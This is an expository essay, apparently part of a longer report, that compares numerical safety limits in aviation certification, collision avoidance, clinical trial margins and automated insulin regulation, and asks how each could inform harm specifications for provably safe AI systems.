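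Manufacturers mostly reach such low failure rates through redundancy. Suppose an aircraft has two control channels, either of which can fly it, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels, the rate rises to 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The shared gas pipeline had the same effect on the island's generators.

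A backup may also have failed already without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure. The FAA acknowledges that, until the 2024 revision, its regulations didn't prevent it from certifying an aircraft on which a latent failure and one further failure could cause a catastrophe. The new rule limits the chance that the backup has already failed to 1 in 1,000, and the rate of the further failure to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. A design can't be at both limits, because the combined rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the one-in-a-billion limit. If the main channel fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, the chance that the backup has already failed must be 1 in 10,000 or less. A backup that also fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour would therefore have to be checked every 10 hours.

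A harm specification based on rule 25.1309 would need at least two parts. For each catastrophic failure condition i, and a typical flight of T hours:

ψᵢ(π, m) = P(condition i occurs during the flight) ÷ T ≤ 10⁻⁹

For a risk confined to one phase of flight, T is one hour. The second part is that no single failure in the world model may lead to a catastrophic state. The first part resembles a loss-of-load expectation and the second resembles N-1. The electricity sector uses those two rules for different purposes, but aviation requires the same design to meet both. An AI system with a proven catastrophic failure rate of one in ten billion would meet the numerical limit, but the FAA would normally still reject it if one fault in the AI could bring the aircraft down.

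### Where the billion came from

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s Britain's aviation authority estimated that a severe accident happened about once in a million flight hours, and that roughly 10% of these accidents resulted from problems with the aircraft's systems. It concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. According to the FAA, the Concorde standard limited only this total rate and relied on the rule against single failures, with no separate number for each catastrophic failure condition.

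The total was hard to check, because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it until they had analysed all its systems together. When the British authority carried the Concorde standard over into its general requirements, it assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

| Step | Figure | Kind of step |
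|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million flight hours | Data, rounded |
| Share due to the aircraft's systems | 10% | Data, roughly estimated |
| New designs should do no worse | 1 per 10 million hours | Choice |
| Number of catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | Convention |
| Equal shares | 1 per billion hours | Convention |

The choice is in the third row. Regulators could have required new aircraft to be ten times safer than the old ones, which would have given a limit of 10⁻¹⁰. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, earlier European guidance on the same rule, argues only that it "seems reasonable" not to allow new designs a higher rate of such accidents than the existing rate. Unlike the derivation of Britain's 3 hours of LOLE, this one has no term for cost, so it can't show whether a safer aircraft would have been worth the money.

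The same European guidance describes the figure of 100 as "assumed, arbitrarily", but it affects the result as much as the accident record does. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have a total rate of one in a million. That equals the whole accident rate the British started from, including the 90% of accidents unrelated to systems. Real designs do better than the limit on many conditions, so the actual total should be lower, but the limit doesn't guarantee this.

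The FAA adopted the British approach in its 1982 guidance and has kept the values unchanged, reasoning that aircraft certified this way have had an acceptable safety record. American electricity planners kept the one-day-in-ten-years rule for much the same reason. Aviation's record is good evidence for its methods as a whole, which include fail-safe design and much engineering judgement, but weaker evidence for the one-in-a-billion figure itself, since nobody has tried using the figure without the other methods.

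The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. If such an air taxi had only twenty catastrophic failure conditions, the limit would hold their total probability to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, five times stricter than for the airliner in the original calculation. That may well be desirable over a city, but it would be an accidental result of copying a figure derived for an airliner with a hundred such conditions.

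For an AI developer, aviation's figure still has an advantage over LOLE, because regulators have already apportioned it down to individual failure conditions. The manufacturer then divides each condition's allowance among the systems that could contribute to it. If the hydraulics, the electrical supply or an AI controller could cause loss of pitch control, their combined probability of doing so must fit within the same 10⁻⁹. An AI system that could contribute to five catastrophic conditions would need a share of each condition's allowance.

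### Software has a level instead of a rate

The calculations so far concern parts that break. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in it is present from the first flight and stays hidden until certain inputs expose it. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that stops a component from working as intended, and an error as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA doesn't count them as failures.

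Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing everything it could do. This is impossible for complex software, so manufacturers use what the FAA calls development assurance, a set of planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors. Each function has a development assurance level, from A (the most rigorous) to E, based on how severe the consequences of a malfunction would be. For software, manufacturers usually meet the required level by following DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011.

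| Level | Severity if the software misbehaves | DO-178C objectives | Tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage of the code required |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

An objective is something the developer must show, for example that each part of the code traces back to a requirement. At level A, someone other than the author has to check many of the objectives. The last column shows how the levels differ in practice. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. One test can execute every statement, and two can produce both outcomes. Level A requires at least three, because the tests must show that each condition can change the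 outcome by itself. The three tests are on the ground with the lever pulled, in the air with the lever pulled, and on the ground with the lever not pulled.

None of this produces a probability. RTCA's DO-178C warns that a software level doesn't imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers can't use the level in their calculations the way they use hardware failure rates. If the two control channels in the earlier example run the same program, a mistake in it affects both at once, and the 10⁻¹⁰ figure doesn't account for that mistake. The FAA requires manufacturers to consider errors shared between channels, but they do so by examining the design and how it was developed.

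A developer of verified AI could therefore borrow the number or the level, but neither fits well. The number is at least meaningful for an AI controller if the world model includes probabilities for what the controller will encounter. If a controller mishandles a certain combination of wind and sensor noise, its failure rate is the rate at which flights produce that combination. But whether or not anyone could demonstrate it, a limit of 10⁻⁹ on that rate would be a new requirement, which certifiers have not imposed on conventional flight software. Aviation's safety record would not support the limit either, because the software behind that record never had to meet it.

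Engineers have plenty of experience applying level A, but to a different kind of program. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with few decisions, so a handful of tests can exercise all of it. Its behaviour depends almost entirely on the numbers it learned. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) consider that existing certification standards may not be adequate for such systems. Their report, which the FAA sponsored but has not adopted as policy, examines a hypothetical system in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline after touchdown and which way it is pointing. They assumed level A to make the analysis demanding. They build an argument that connects the network's training data, accuracy and robustness to the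 hazards of the whole aircraft, rather than calculating a failure rate for the network.

A proof could still help a developer meet the level. A supplement to DO-178C allows formal proofs to replace some reviews and tests. A verifier's result would count as evidence for particular objectives. This is a weaker claim than a guaranteed one-in-a-billion failure rate, but it is much closer to how aviation treats software.

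### Collision avoidance and the price of a false alarm

Aviation does judge one piece of decision-making software by a probability. Airliners carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote its rules by hand. Researchers working for the FAA, many of them at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had a computer derive the rules for its successor, ACAS X, from a model of how aircraft encounter each other.

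The model describes the situation by quantities such as the difference in height, how fast each aircraft is climbing, and the time left until they are closest. From each situation s, an action a (an instruction or silence) leads to various next situations s′ with known probabilities. The designers assign a cost c to undesirable events, and the computer works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the action with the lowest expected total cost J:

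J(s) = minₐ [c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)]

The result is a large table of costs, which the aircraft consults about once a second. Suppose, using invented figures, that a near-collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01, and that the chance of a near-collision is 3% if the system stays silent and 1% if it alerts. The expected cost is 0.03 for staying silent and 0.02 for alerting (0.01 for the remaining risk plus 0.01 for the alert itself), so the system alerts. If the designers had set the cost of an alert at 0.03, the expected cost of alerting would be 0.04 and the system would stay silent.

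Designers have to penalise alerts because an unnecessary one sends an aircraft away from the height that air traffic control gave it, and pilots who receive many of them may stop obeying. A penalty of 0.01 per alert means the designers will accept up to a hundred extra alerts to prevent one near-collision. The optimisation can't produce this figure, so the designers of ACAS X adjusted the penalties over many rounds of simulation, looking at both the safety of the results and how often the system alerted.

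The main measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near-collision conventionally means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If a million simulated encounters produce 2,000 near-collisions without the system and 200 with it, the risk ratio is 0.1. The 200 may include 20 that would not have happened without the system. Engineers can report these induced near-collisions separately, as a ratio of 0.01. This induced ratio is very close to the specification in Dalrymple's 2024 thesis that counts only the harm an AI adds.

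The risk ratio would translate easily into a harm specification, since calculating it already involves evaluating a policy within a world model. It is measured per encounter, so it doesn't limit collisions per flight hour. If heavier traffic doubles the number of encounters per hour, the same risk ratio allows twice as many near-collisions. To set an absolute limit, a developer would have to combine the ratio with an estimate of how often encounters happen.

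The ratio also depends on the pilots, who carry out ACAS X's instructions. In the standard simulations, a pilot begins to respond about five seconds after the first instruction, with a moderate pull or push on the controls. Pilots who respond later, or not at all, make the true ratio worse than the calculated one.

### The 737 MAX

An assumption about pilots also determined how Boeing certified MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

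In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed Boeing's safety assessment and found that Boeing had classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic. The FAA allows a major condition to occur about 10⁻⁵ times per hour, ten thousand times the rate it allows for a catastrophic one. It also bans designs in which a single failure can cause a catastrophic condition, but not a major one. Had Boeing classified the condition as catastrophic, a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger it would have been unacceptable, however reliable the sensor was.

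The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem, correct it within about three seconds using the ordinary controls, and switch off the motor that moves the tail if the trouble continued. Boeing's simulator tests moved the tail as MCAS would, but they didn't reproduce the faulty sensor, which on the real flights also set off several warnings at once. According to the House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

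Three crews are known to have faced the fault in service. The Indonesian investigators found that the fault had also occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when the crew switched off the motor and landed safely. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit. These are too few cases to estimate a rate, but they are hard to reconcile with an assumption that crews always cope.

The FAA's method encourages that assumption. It doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the warnings are recognisable and the necessary actions don't overload the crew, the manufacturer may treat those actions as successful. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 hours. This never causes a crash if pilots always recover, but if they fail once in a hundred times, it causes a crash every 10 million hours, which is a hundred times the catastrophic limit.

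A proof of the MCAS code would not have revealed any of this, because the software did what its designers had specified. Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical systems, state in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements, even though the industry mostly verifies software by reviewing and testing it. They trace the accidents to faults in the requirements and in the hazard analysis behind them. On the 737 MAX, nobody had dealt properly with the likelihood and consequences of a single sensor fault.

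They make the same criticism of guaranteed safe AI. They divide safety engineering into eight steps and find that guaranteed safe AI explicitly covers three, which roughly correspond to the world model, the specification and the verifier. The missing steps include searching systematically for hazards and checking that the requirements cover them all, which they regard as among the most important and failure-prone. The aviation record supports them on conventional software, where verification is slow but well understood. It is less informative about neural networks, which they agree are much harder to verify, so an AI system could plausibly fail at both the requirements and verification stages.

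In response to a 2020 law, the FAA's new guidance places more emphasis on documenting how quickly pilots respond to failures. Under this guidance, manufacturers who rely on the crew should also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and they should not use crew action as a substitute for good design. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they indicate a steep angle.

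A world model could represent the pilot's response time as a range, like the households' water use in the tank example. With a range of three to fifteen seconds instead of a fixed three seconds, a verifier would have had to check slow responses too, and might have found that one faulty sensor could lead to a crash. Somebody would still have had to choose the fifteen-second limit, since the FAA's table of severities and probabilities doesn't give one.

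## What do clinical safety margins require?

ACAS X's risk ratio compares flying with the system to flying without it. Medical regulators also make comparisons, but usually between a new treatment and the one patients already receive. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss of benefit, relative to the established treatment, allowed in a trial of the new one. Because it limits only the difference between the two treatments, it doesn't limit the total number of patients harmed.

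Researchers run non-inferiority trials mainly for ethical reasons. Once doctors know that a treatment saves lives, they can't give half the patients a placebo to find out whether a new one works. They instead give that half the established treatment and check that the new one isn't much worse.

### How the FDA chooses a margin

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains how to choose a margin. Manufacturers first pool past trials to estimate the established treatment's effect compared with a placebo. They take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval as a cautious estimate, called M₁. M₂ is the largest part of M₁ that patients could acceptably lose, and the FDA treats the choice of M₂ as a matter of clinical judgement. A new treatment passes if the 95% confidence interval from its own trial rules out a loss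 as large as M₂.

Suppose past trials show that the standard way of dosing a drug raises the success rate by at least 20 percentage points over no treatment, and regulators want to preserve half of that. The margin is 10 points. In a new trial, 500 patients receive standard doses and the treatment succeeds in 80% of them. An AI system chooses the doses for another 500, and the treatment succeeds in 78%. The difference and its 95% confidence interval are:

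−0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 500 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500) ≈ −0.07 to +0.03

The AI system could be up to 7 points worse, so it passes. If the regulators had wanted to preserve three-quarters of the benefit, the margin would have been 5 points, and the system would have failed on the same data.

The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves the blood clots that cause heart attacks. Past trials suggested that the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower bound of 2.1. The FDA wanted to preserve half of that lower bound, so the trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase, or about one extra death for every 95 patients. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

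The FDA acknowledges that trials typically preserve half of the effect at least partly because preserving more would make them impractically large. If both ways of dosing truly succeed in 80% of patients, a trial with a 90% chance of passing needs about 340 patients in each group at a margin of 10 percentage points, 1,350 at 5 points and 8,400 at 2. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter. It rejects any "arbitrary achievable margin" and adds that preserving a fraction of the benefit is not in itself a clinical justification. If a treatment cures 90% of patients and only 10% recover without it, preserving half of the effect would let the cure rate fall to 50%.

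The agencies also differ on whether a treatment's other advantages can justify a wider margin. The FDA may allow one for a drug with fewer serious side effects. Under the European draft, assumed advantages are not a reason for a wider margin, so a company that expects AI dosing to be more convenient would have to show this in the trial and let regulators weigh it afterwards.

The sample-size problem is largely irrelevant to a verifier, which calculates the difference within a world model and needs no extra patients to prove a smaller one. A developer who copies the usual half is therefore copying a concession to a different way of gathering evidence. (Patients would still be necessary to check the model, and a small difference in outcomes demands a very accurate model.) With π₀ as the standard way of dosing, the specification would be:

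ψ(π, m) = max(0, P(success under π₀) − P(success under π)) ≤ 0.10

This counts only the harm the AI adds compared with existing care. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also proposed counting only added harm, but used an AI that does nothing as the baseline.

A margin can also go out of date. M₁ comes from old trials, and the new trial usually has no placebo group to check it against. The death rate among heart-attack patients given only a placebo fell over time. If that rate halves and streptokinase still prevents the same proportion of deaths, its benefit falls from 2.1 points to 1.05, and a drug with no benefit would then fall within a margin of 1.05. This is why the FDA switched to relative margins for later clot-dissolving drugs.

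A safety margin is easier to meet in a careless trial, because patients who skip doses or take extra medicines make the two groups look more alike. In a trial of AI dosing, doctors who overrule the AI whenever its dose looks wrong would also make the groups look more alike. The result would show that doctors and the AI together do about as well as doctors alone, but little about what happens if the hospital later stops checking the doses.

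### Downward drift

Suppose a second company compares its product with the AI system instead of the standard doses, and keeps the margin of 10 points. The AI system has to preserve only 10 of the original 20 points of benefit, and the new product could lose the other 10 and still pass. After two successful trials, patients could do no better than with no treatment. Statisticians call this drift "biocreep".

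That is the worst case, and a product at the margin has only a 2.5% chance of passing. But with 500 patients in each group, a product that is truly 5 points worse than its comparator has a nearly even chance of passing, and four such products in a row would use up the whole 20 points.

The FDA's method slows the drift if manufacturers apply it properly. The second company may count on only the benefit that the AI system has demonstrated. If that benefit is 10 points, preserving half of it gives a margin of 5, and the next product's margin is 2.5. The guaranteed benefit still halves each time, but each trial must be about four times as large as the last, so further trials soon become too expensive.

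Drift could be faster with software, because a developer may release several versions a year. Regulators have begun to write rules for AI devices that change after approval. A harm specification can prevent drift by keeping π₀ fixed. If the developer compares every version with the original way of dosing, the total loss can't exceed 10 points. But ordinary care may improve in the meantime, and a system that still passes against π₀ may then be much worse than what a good hospital offers.

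### The limits for diabetes drugs

The FDA's non-inferiority guidance covers whether a drug works and explicitly excludes using such trials to evaluate safety. However, the agency did once set a numerical limit on harm for a whole class of drugs. In 2007, an analysis of earlier trials raised concerns that rosiglitazone (Avandia), a widely used diabetes drug, could increase the risk of a heart attack. The FDA responded by recommending that manufacturers test new diabetes drugs for harm to the heart and blood vessels (Mezher, 2020, *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*).

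The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) sets limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients taking the new drug, divided by the rate in the comparison group. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. Because the limits apply to the upper end of the interval, the estimate itself had to be lower still. The FDA added that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end was below 1.8.

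The guidance has no derivation for either number, but some arithmetic suggests why there are two. If a drug truly leaves the risk unchanged, a trial with two equal groups and a 90% chance of passing needs roughly this many events:

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln limit)²

This comes to about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for a limit of 1.3. With 611 events, the drug passes only if the estimated ratio is below about 1.11. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, a trial of 10,000 patients needs about three years to reach 611 events. The looser limit probably let companies start selling a drug before they had finished collecting evidence for the stricter one.

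The number of extra events a ratio implies also depends on who takes the drug. At an underlying rate of 2% a year, a true ratio of 1.3 means six extra events per 1,000 patients each year. For younger patients with a rate of 0.2%, it means fewer than one.

By 2020, according to Mezher, none of the large trials that followed had found an increased risk. The FDA had already asked an advisory committee to review those trials in October 2018 and to discuss, among other questions, whether to keep both limits. In March 2020 the FDA (2020) announced it was withdrawing the 2008 guidance. Under its new draft guidance, the requirements after approval depend on any warning signs in a drug's earlier trials. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) contrasts this with the "one-size-fits-all" limits of 2008.

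The clean results could mean that the limits were unnecessary, or that companies dropped riskier drugs they expected to fail, in which case the limits worked before any large trial began. The trials alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who copied the 1.3 limit into a specification in 2019 would have been using an abandoned standard a year later, even though a proof against that specification would still have been valid.

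### Automated insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the body stops making insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages blood vessels, kidneys and nerves over years, while too much can cause coma or death within hours. An automated system has a glucose monitor, an insulin pump and software that sets the dose. It is the closest match in medicine to the water tank, because the software has to keep a measured quantity within a band while meals disturb it unpredictably. But the system can only push glucose down. The pump can't remove insulin, so after an overdose glucose keeps falling until the insulin wears off or the patient eats.

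The usual target range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). *Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) cites an internationally agreed target of at least 70% of readings within this range, with strict limits on time below 70 mg/dL.

The monitor has numerical requirements of its own. The FDA set them when it classified the Dexcom G6 in 2018, and they are now part of federal regulations through the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). A manufacturer has to compare the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of the patients' blood:

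| Monitor reading | Close to the blood value | Not wildly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| All readings | Over 87% within 20% | |

The study has to demonstrate each percentage with 95% confidence. The monitor may never show a value below 70 mg/dL when the blood value is above 180, or a value above 180 when the blood value is below 70. At most 1% of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

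These rules are unusually precise, and a developer could put them straight into a world model. But they classify readings by the glucose level the monitor shows, not the actual level in the blood, which determines the danger. Suppose glucose is actually 60 in 4% of a study's measurements, and the monitor shows 80 in half of those cases. The wrong readings fall in the middle band, where they make up only about 2% of the total. Each is 33% too high, so it doesn't count as wildly wrong. If the monitor is otherwise accurate, it meets every limit while missing half of all lows. The manufacturer has to state on the label how many alerts the monitor misses, but the FDA sets no maximum.

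The percentages also do not limit how errors cluster. A sensor that reports every five minutes for ten days produces 2,880 readings, and 1% of them covers nearly two and a half hours. That many errors scattered over ten days would do little damage, but the same number in a row during one night could lead the software to deliver a dangerous amount of insulin. The FDA requires consistent performance over the life of the sensor but sets no numerical threshold for it.

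### Virtual patients

The best-known world model for these systems is the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padua. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the FDA accepted it in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin systems. Its 300 virtual patients are split equally among adults, adolescents and children, and it also simulates errors in the monitor and the pump. *Diabetes Technology* reports that it simulates a full day in under two seconds, but cautions that good performance in the simulator doesn't guarantee good performance in people.

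The model was incomplete even though a regulator had accepted it. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions left out how a patient's response to insulin changes over the day, so the same meal produced an identical glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. They also omitted the rise in glucose that many patients have around dawn. A proof based on either version would not have covered these effects, which were added in the 2017 version.

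The 300 virtual patients are also only a sample. Even if they represent real patients fairly, a controller that works for all of them could still fail for about one real patient in a hundred.

Developers of AI controllers already rely on this kind of testing. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* describes software that learns by trial and error to dose insulin, with a separate limiter as a safeguard. The researchers tested it on 20 simulated patients. The design resembles ARIA's gatekeeper in outline, but these simulations do not prove that it is safe.

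### A proof that glucose stays in range

Proofs exist for insulin controllers. *GlucOS* (2024), a paper on secure insulin delivery, cites a data-driven verification method that Kushner and colleagues published in 2018. Singh and colleagues prove that their controller always keeps glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Their proof is much easier because the controller is a fixed formula with no machine learning.

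Their world model tracks glucose, the insulin in the blood, and the delayed effect of that insulin. Let G be the amount by which glucose exceeds the patient's resting level R. Then:

rate of change of G = −S × G − X × (G + R) + D

S measures how strongly the body returns glucose to its resting level without extra insulin, X is the current effect of insulin, and D is the glucose arriving from food. Singh and colleagues assume only that a patient's characteristics lie within certain ranges and that D stays between zero and some maximum.

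As with the tank, the proof checks the edges of the band. At 180 the controller commands the maximum insulin effect, and glucose is sure to fall if X × 180 exceeds D. At 70 it commands none, but earlier insulin is still working. In the example, the resting level is 80, so G is −10. With a typical S of 0.028 per minute, the body raises glucose by 0.28 mg/dL a minute, while the leftover insulin lowers it by 70 × X. Glucose therefore recovers only if X is below 0.004 per minute. Further conditions ensure that the pump is powerful enough and that insulin clears from the body quickly enough for X to follow the controller's commands.

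Singh and colleagues ran 300 simulations of this model with varying patients and meals, and glucose never left the band. They then tested the controller on six virtual patients eating three meals a day in a more detailed simulator, which tracks 13 quantities instead of three. Glucose never fell below 70, but it was above 180 for an average of 6.6% of the time, or about 95 minutes a day, and for 10.4% in the worst patient. These results are still far better than the clinical target, and they don't refute the theorem, which concerns the simpler model. But the result changed with the world model, and the more detailed simulator is also a simplification of a real patient.

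The proof is also poorly matched to the FDA's monitor requirements, because it needs a firm limit on how wrong the controller's estimates can be. Singh and colleagues set this limit at three standard deviations, although about one value in 370 from a normal distribution falls outside that range. A monitor that only just meets the FDA's rules may be more than 40% wrong in nearly 1% of readings. A developer who combined such a monitor with the proven controller would have no proof for the system as a whole.

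### What the specification would contain

A specification could limit the expected share of time that patient p spends on either side of the band:

E[share of time below 70] ≤ a

E[share of time above 180] ≤ b

Singh and colleagues' theorem sets both a and b to zero, while the clinical target allows them to total up to 0.30, with a much smaller than b. A limit of zero would reject a controller that did well on the detailed simulator, but a limit of 0.30 could let a verifier accept one that leaves a patient at 200 mg/dL for seven hours every night. Doctors can use the 70% target sensibly because they look at the whole record and adjust the treatment, which a verifier does not do.

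Like loss-of-load expectation, time below 70 ignores depth. An hour at 69 counts as much as an hour at 40, which is a medical emergency. Doctors partly correct for this by recording time below 54 separately, and a specification should do the same.

Some dangers would be missing. Exercise can lower glucose sharply, but Singh and colleagues' model has no term for it, and D can't be negative. A blocked tube between the pump and the patient would break the assumption that the insulin arrives. If the whole system may spend a certain share of time below 70, neither the monitor rules nor the clinical target specifies how much of that time the monitor may cause and how much is left for the software. The FDA does list the use of an inadequate monitor with automated dosing as a risk, and it lists some monitors under the same regulation only for patients who decide their own doses.

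### Averages and individual patients

A non-inferiority margin applies to a group of patients as a whole. In the dosing example, the AI system's success rate was 2 percentage points lower. In every 100 patients, it might have failed 2 whom the standard doses would have helped and made no difference to the rest. Or it might have failed 12 such patients and helped 10 whom the standard doses would have failed. The trial can't show which happened, because each patient receives only one kind of dosing. But a doctor owes a duty to each patient, and can't excuse a foreseeably bad dose by pointing out that another patient did better.

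The same thing can happen with an insulin target. If 19 patients spend 77% of their time in range and one spends 37%, the average is 75%. The group meets the 70% target even though one patient is at serious risk.

A proof can do better than a trial here, because the specification can require the limits to hold for every patient p in the world model. One patient's good result then can't offset another's bad one. Singh and colleagues' theorem has this form, but it covers only patients whose characteristics lie within the stated ranges. A patient whose pregnancy or illness changes her response to insulin may fall outside them, and the controller would need some way to detect this. Wider ranges would include more people, but they make the proof's conditions harder to satisfy, and a controller cautious enough for everyone may treat most patients less well.

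### Benefit against risk

Medical device law mostly avoids fixed limits on harm. Regulators in many countries recognise ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which sets no acceptable failure rate. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, and compares the result with criteria it sets itself. It then reduces the risks, preferably by improving the design rather than adding warnings. If a risk is still too high and can't practicably be reduced further, the manufacturer must show that the medical benefit outweighs it. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting evidence and revisit its conclusions.

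A developer can borrow this procedure to get the systematic search for hazards that Bloomfield and Rushby find missing from guaranteed safe AI. But the procedure doesn't set a limit for the specification, so the developer would still have to choose one, which borrowing a standard was meant to avoid.

A treatment can be ruled out for missing a numerical threshold, but regulators still make their own judgement about one that meets it. Under *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations for Medical Devices* (2013), the FDA considers the main clinical studies as part of an overall assessment of benefit and risk. The European Medicines Agency likewise warns that meeting a non-inferiority margin doesn't guarantee a drug a favourable decision.

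A verifier could weigh benefits against harms only if someone gave it an exchange rate between them. Suppose an insulin controller spares each patient two hours a day of glucose above 180 mg/dL, but causes one extra coma a year among every 200 patients. That is 146,000 fewer hours of high glucose for each extra coma. A patient who lives alone might refuse a trade that a patient with a partner at home might accept, so consent matters. The designers of ACAS X had to set a similar exchange rate when they chose the penalty for an alert. Device regulators don't publish one for comas and hours of high glucose, and they can reach a different balance for each product.

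## Can anyone prove that an AI system meets such a small failure rate?

Nobody can show by testing that an AI system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A mathematical proof can support such a claim only if the model behind it is almost certainly right, or if the rest of the aircraft limits the damage when the model is wrong. The limits in electricity and medicine are much looser, and ordinary evidence can show that a system meets some of them.

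### Three billion hours

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that a system failing at that rate would have had only a 5% chance of surviving it:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t ≈ 3 ÷ λ

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour takes about three billion hours of testing without a failure. If one failure occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

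Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They thought such systems would usually be too expensive to test more than ten copies at once, and with ten the average wait is 114,000 years.

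Tests can also run faster than real time, which helps if the system makes few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing a program with one input a day to the target would take about 1.3 years, while a flight-control program with ten inputs a second would need over a million years. Even the 1.3-year figure is optimistic, because systems with infrequent inputs usually do more work on each one, and somebody has to check every answer. Testing an AI controller also requires a simulator to produce the inputs, and the simulator is a world model with its own errors.

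The test inputs also have to resemble those the system will encounter in service. A million faultless hours in dry weather are very little evidence of how often a landing system will fail in snow.

### Repairs and duplicate programs

Engineers normally repair each fault they find, so software improves during testing. Reliability growth models use the record of past failures to predict how reliable the repaired program will be. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the improvement continued at the same pace, the program would meet the flight-control requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

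Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows because testers tend to find the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones. During tests of a command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

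A repair can also introduce a worse fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it hasn't. Neural networks make this harder, because retraining one to correct a mistake can change how it responds to inputs it used to handle well.

Another option is to have separate teams write two programs for the same task, as a software version of redundant control channels. This works only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can establish that by experiment. Showing that the two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours would take as much testing as showing that a single program fails that rarely. Experiments with separately written programs gave them more reason to doubt that such programs fail independently. Two neural networks trained on the same images could easily fail on the same inputs.

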